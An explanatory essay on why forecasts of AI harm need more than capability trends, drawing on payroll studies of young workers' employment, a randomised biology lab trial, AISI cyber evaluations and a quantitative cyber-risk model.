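Timeline models forecast only what AI systems will be able to do. Whether those systems cause harm also depends on who can use them, what those people want and how well others protect themselves. Many forecasts of harm nevertheless model capability alone.

### The links between capability and damage

For deliberate misuse, the expected harm in a year is roughly the product of five quantities:

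attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt works × chance that defences fail × damage per success

The number of attackers depends on intent and on access to suitable AI. Capability mainly affects the chance that an attempt succeeds. In this invented example, each attacker makes one attempt a year and each success costs $2 million.

| | Attackers | Chance that an attempt works | Chance that defences fail | Expected harm |
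|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | $2 million |
| AI makes attempts more effective | 1,000 | 4% | 10% | $8 million |
| Defenders improve as well | 1,000 | 4% | 2.5% | $2 million |
| Defences stay the same, but easier attacks attract more people | 3,000 | 4% | 10% | $24 million |

A forecaster who models only AI capability might predict a fourfold rise in harm. This assumes that the drivers left out of the model, such as defenses and the number of attackers, will not change. If defenders keep up, harm will not rise at all. If they do not, and easier attacks triple the number of attackers, harm will rise twelvefold. Critics of any forecast that omits drivers have to show which of them will change and in which direction.

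Job losses from AI depend on a similar chain of events, but without an attacker. AI has to be able to do the work, and employers have to adopt it and then hire fewer people instead of producing more. New kinds of work may then replace some of the lost jobs.

### Jobs: what the payroll records show

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on whether such losses have begun. The paper uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks.

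Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Firms had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

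The 19% is a raw comparison between occupations, so it could reflect trouble at the kinds of firms that employ many exposed workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by comparing occupations within the same firm in the same month. A firm that loses orders and cuts its young staff by 10% in every occupation doesn't affect this comparison, but a firm that hires fewer programmers and as many sales assistants as before does.

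Comparing workers within firms excludes the most rival explanations, and it gives a smaller and less certain effect than the headline figure. The shortfall for young workers was about 7% in the most exposed group and 11% in the next. These estimates are also less stable than the raw gap. Under the stricter sample rules of the study's first version, the estimate for the most exposed group fell from about 11% in 2025 to 5% in 2026 and was no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for the next group rose slightly, from 10% to 12%.

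### Rival explanations for the gap

Several other drivers changed at about the same time as AI. As with greenhouse gases and the Sun, each should leave its own pattern.

| Possible driver | Ages most affected | Occupations most affected | Firms most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | The young, if AI is best at beginners' tasks | Those in which people use AI to automate work | Those that adopt AI |
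| Higher interest rates | All ages, though a hiring freeze hurts the young most | Those sensitive to borrowing costs, such as construction | Those that depend on credit |
| Correction of pandemic over-hiring | Recent hires of any age | Computer occupations | Technology firms |
| Remote work | The young, who need training and supervision | Those that people can do from home | Those that went remote |

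The age pattern and part of the occupational pattern fit an AI explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. In occupations where people used Claude more to automate tasks, young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of such use, and the effect faded with age. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people used Claude more to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check the pattern across firms because ADP's records do not identify employers.

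Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, since they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Google economists offered this explanation when the first version of the study appeared, according to Fortune (2026). But the occupations most exposed to interest rates tend to be less exposed to AI. Controlling for interest-rate exposure left the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI at 18 percentage points, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. This is fairly strong evidence against interest rates as the main cause. However, the measure of interest-rate exposure relies on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may understate how higher rates affected office work.

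Pandemic over-hiring also explains less of the fall in young people's employment than it first seems to. Compared with the occupations least exposed to AI, their employment in the most exposed ones rose 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, returned to roughly that level by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points below it. A correction for over-hiring should have ended near the 2018–2019 level. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms changed the result little.

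The economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. AI therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged or deepened it.

Deming suspects remote work, the alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that many studies of AI and jobs omit this driver. Beginners who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so firms gain less from hiring them. The occupations exposed to AI are also largely those that people can do from home, and the rank correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work is 0.77.

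Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analyzed AI and remote work separately, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the share of hires going to juniors, and the same increase in remote-work exposure with a fall of 1.69 points. When they included both, the AI effect shrank to 0.41 points, while the remote-work effect shrank only to 1.42. They found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 later shifted their hiring away from juniors. They do not claim to have ruled out a large effect of AI on jobs.

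Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on the ADP data and got the opposite result. When they included both drivers, the AI effect in 2025 became more negative, going from −1.06 to −1.52 points, while the remote-work effect went from slightly negative to slightly positive. They attribute the contrast to the samples, since Lambert and Schindler's data come mostly from online CVs. The studies also define juniors differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age, while Lambert and Schindler use job title and work history.

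When two drivers overlap this much, occupations exposed mainly to one of them are more informative. Bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are exposed to AI but mostly cannot work from home. Among young workers in such non-remote occupations, employment still grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in the payroll data, but it could explain part of it. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in remote-exposed occupations and no consistent harm in AI-exposed ones, which supports a role for remote work.

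Controlling for education weakens the AI explanation more than any other control. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap fell to 9 points and was only marginally significant. The payroll data cannot show which of two explanations for this drop is right. If graduates' prospects worsened for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, AI caused at most the remaining half of the gap. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect.

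### How far the job findings carry

Unemployment figures are less alarming. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites Fairlie and Wu (2026), who found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. This is compatible with the payroll gap, because a graduate who takes a job in a less exposed occupation is not unemployed. In the ADP sample, growth in the less exposed occupations offset most of the losses, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

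The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees. This is a good argument against blaming AI for the general weakness of the youth labour market. It is a weaker argument against blaming AI for a gap between occupations, which can open up in a weak economy or a strong one.

The gap may also be smaller nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with an interval that included zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial firms and disagreed most about education, health and public administration. Multiplying the 19% by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs will probably overstate the national loss.

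Rost and Stephany tested a different link, the employer's decision. They asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and randomly varied whether the work was standardised or required judgement. Managers who read about work requiring judgement were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. These answers concern an imagined case rather than actual hiring, but they suggest that a forecast based only on job titles leaves out an important driver, because employers may redesign beginners' jobs instead of abolishing them.

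The payroll study rules out shocks that affect a whole firm equally and makes interest rates and over-hiring unlikely as main causes, but remote work and changes in education could still be partial causes. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by the same researchers, says that whether AI is responsible cannot yet be answered definitively. Even if AI caused the entire 11% fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, that fall is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

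### Biology: from written tests to laboratory work

Fears that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons rest largely on written tests. Leading language models outperform experts on questions about biological knowledge, planning experiments and troubleshooting them. These tests don't measure whether an untrained person could use the models' advice, which also requires asking the right questions, recognising mistakes and doing the physical lab work.

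*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work in biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either language models or the internet alone. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill, motivation and even drivers that nobody has thought of, so omitting those drivers does not bias the comparison. The researchers also registered their analysis in advance, which prevented them from choosing a favourable outcome afterwards.

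The main measure was completing the whole sequence of tasks. About four people (5.2%) in the group with AI did so, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without it. For a typical single task, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A forecaster who predicted laboratory success directly from written test results would have expected a much larger difference. But the trial does not show that the effect was zero. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four, the difference from the five in the comparison group would not have been statistically significant. The estimate per task is also less reassuring than it looks, because gains can multiply across tasks. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely on each of a project's three tasks, it would make overall success 2.7 times as likely. At the ends of the estimate's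 interval, overall success would be 0.4 or 18 times as likely.

AI appears to help more with the written part of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI also reported that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI's help. The fivefold figure and the 1.4-fold figure measure different steps, so both can be right. A risk model that applied the fivefold figure to the whole route from question to finished experiment would include steps that the figure does not measure.

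The trial's main limit is that participants used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better guidance. The result is best treated as one measured input, which researchers can replace by repeating the trial with current models. The trial also covered only novices. People with laboratory training might gain more from AI, because they could carry out advice that a beginner could not, or less, because they already know most of it.

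### Cyberattacks: from completed tasks to damage

AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, much as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI considers it unclear whether they mark the start of a new, faster trend.

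As with METR's chart, the forecasts of capability were too low. Forecasts of damage based on them may not have been too low, because the tasks cover only part of an attack.

AISI's tests on simulated company networks come closer to a real attack. The AI system starts with access to the network and has to work through a long series of steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the true success rate for the 6-in-10 result could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

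A real attacker first has to get in, and the outcome then depends heavily on whether anyone is watching. Suppose an AI system completes the 32 steps 60% of the time when nobody interferes, and a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. The chance that the team never stops it is 0.95³², or 19%, so the attack succeeds 12% of the time. If the team's chance is 2% per step, the attack succeeds 31% of the time. A small change in the team's chance of stopping each step can therefore affect the outcome as much as a large gain in the attacker's ability.

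Defenders can also use AI, for example to find and repair software flaws before anyone exploits them. Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the organisation. A large bank can install a repair within days, while a small hospital may run the same faulty software for years. A single figure for "defence" would hide that difference, and most of the damage might fall on organisations far from the average.

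Harm also depends on what happens after an intrusion. An intruder who reaches a company's files may find nothing worth selling, or the company may restore its systems from backups overnight. The same intrusion could also close a port for a week. Task length has no direct connection with any of these outcomes.

### A risk model with the links written out

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries to include the whole chain. It builds its estimates in five steps.

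1. Choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. Estimate the risk in each scenario without AI, dividing the attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that attackers use.
3. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on the tests Cybench and BountyBench.
4. Ask experts how each part of the risk would change if AI reached a given score. The experts use a Delphi process, in which they revise their estimates after seeing those of others. Language models produce a second set of estimates.
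5. Connect the parts in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, and draw many random samples from it to obtain a range for the total harm.

The model's output includes the proportional increase in expected harm due to AI and the stages of an attack at which AI helps most. This structure is useful because critics can dispute one number at a time. Someone who thinks the estimate of defenders' effectiveness is too low can raise it and see how much the total changes.

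The estimate of risk without AI is the easiest part to check, because insurers and police forces hold records of past attacks, though victims do not report every attack. Evaluators can also correct the model's inputs by replacing assumed test scores with actual ones. For example, a risk model that relied on the median survey forecast for Cybench in 2025 would have needed correcting within a year, because that forecast was 20 points too low.

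The step from test scores to real attacks has the weakest support, because it relies on judgement. Agreement between the experts and the language models would add little evidence, because both learned from much of the same published material. A trial like the one in biology would be better evidence. Researchers could give some teams of licensed testers an AI system and others only ordinary tools, then measure how often each team completed a particular stage of an attack against a network with active defenders.

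Multiplying the estimates for each link raises two further problems. First, errors accumulate. If the typical error in each of five independent estimates is a factor of two, the typical error in their product is a factor of 4.7. Second, the links may depend on one another. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who succeed at each of two stages 90% of the time, and half are beginners who succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50% at each stage, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of passing both. The correct figure is 41%, because those who pass the first stage are mostly experts. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence only if its builders include it.

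### Rare events

For the worst harms, evaluators may have no outcomes to compare with the forecast. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 2% a year and another at 4%. The probability of 20 years without an attack is 67% under the first forecast and 44% under the second, so such a record would favour the lower forecast by only 1.5 to one. If the yearly risks stayed constant, it would take about 145 years without an attack to reach 20 to one.

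Records of damage are misleading for a similar reason. If 99 out of 100 incidents cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million. But a sample of 20 incidents has an 82% chance of including no $1 billion incident, and an analyst who used such a sample would estimate the average at $1 million. More records would help only after a $1 billion incident had happened.

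Evaluators can learn more by testing the links that occur often. Attempted intrusions, successful intrusions and the time defenders take to notice them all provide many observations a year. If a model predicted that AI would have doubled the number of successful intrusions by now and the number has not changed, evaluators have evidence against the model long before any catastrophe. A good record on small incidents would not test the last link, however, because an attack that cuts off electricity to a whole region may depend on failures that play no part in small incidents.

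### Forecasts that change the outcome

Potential victims can react directly to a forecast of harm, whereas a climate projection can affect the climate only through people's emissions. Suppose a forecaster announces a 20% chance of a major attack on hospitals within five years. Governments pay for better defences, the chance falls to 4%, and no attack happens. Critics call the forecast alarmist, and its supporters credit the safeguards. The absence of an attack supports neither side, because it was likely whether the forecast was alarmist or the safeguards worked.

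A conditional projection avoids some of this trouble. The forecaster could state in advance that the chance of harm is 20% with present defences and 4% if most hospitals adopt a named set of safeguards. Evaluators could then check whether hospitals adopted them and judge the matching forecast, as they do when they replace the assumed emissions in an old climate projection with the real ones. A forecaster who names the safeguards only afterwards can explain away any miss, because some defences will always have improved.

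Even a forecast with a stated condition depends on how much the safeguards help, which requires separate evidence. Hospitals rarely all adopt a security measure at once, so evaluators can compare intrusions at hospitals that have it with intrusions at those still waiting. The comparison is fairest if the order of adoption is random, because hospitals that volunteer early may already have been better protected. For safeguards inside an AI system, developers can have testers attempt the same harmful tasks with the safeguards on and off.

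Forecasts can also help cause the harm they predict. The managers in Rost and Stephany's survey expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the following two years. If firms cut trainee posts because they have read that AI will soon do the work, young people's employment will fall before AI can replace them, and the forecast will look correct even if it was wrong about what AI could do. Students who avoid an occupation for the same reason would also reduce the number of young people in it. To separate these effects from actual replacement, researchers would need to know whether the firms that stopped hiring beginners were using AI to do the beginners' work.
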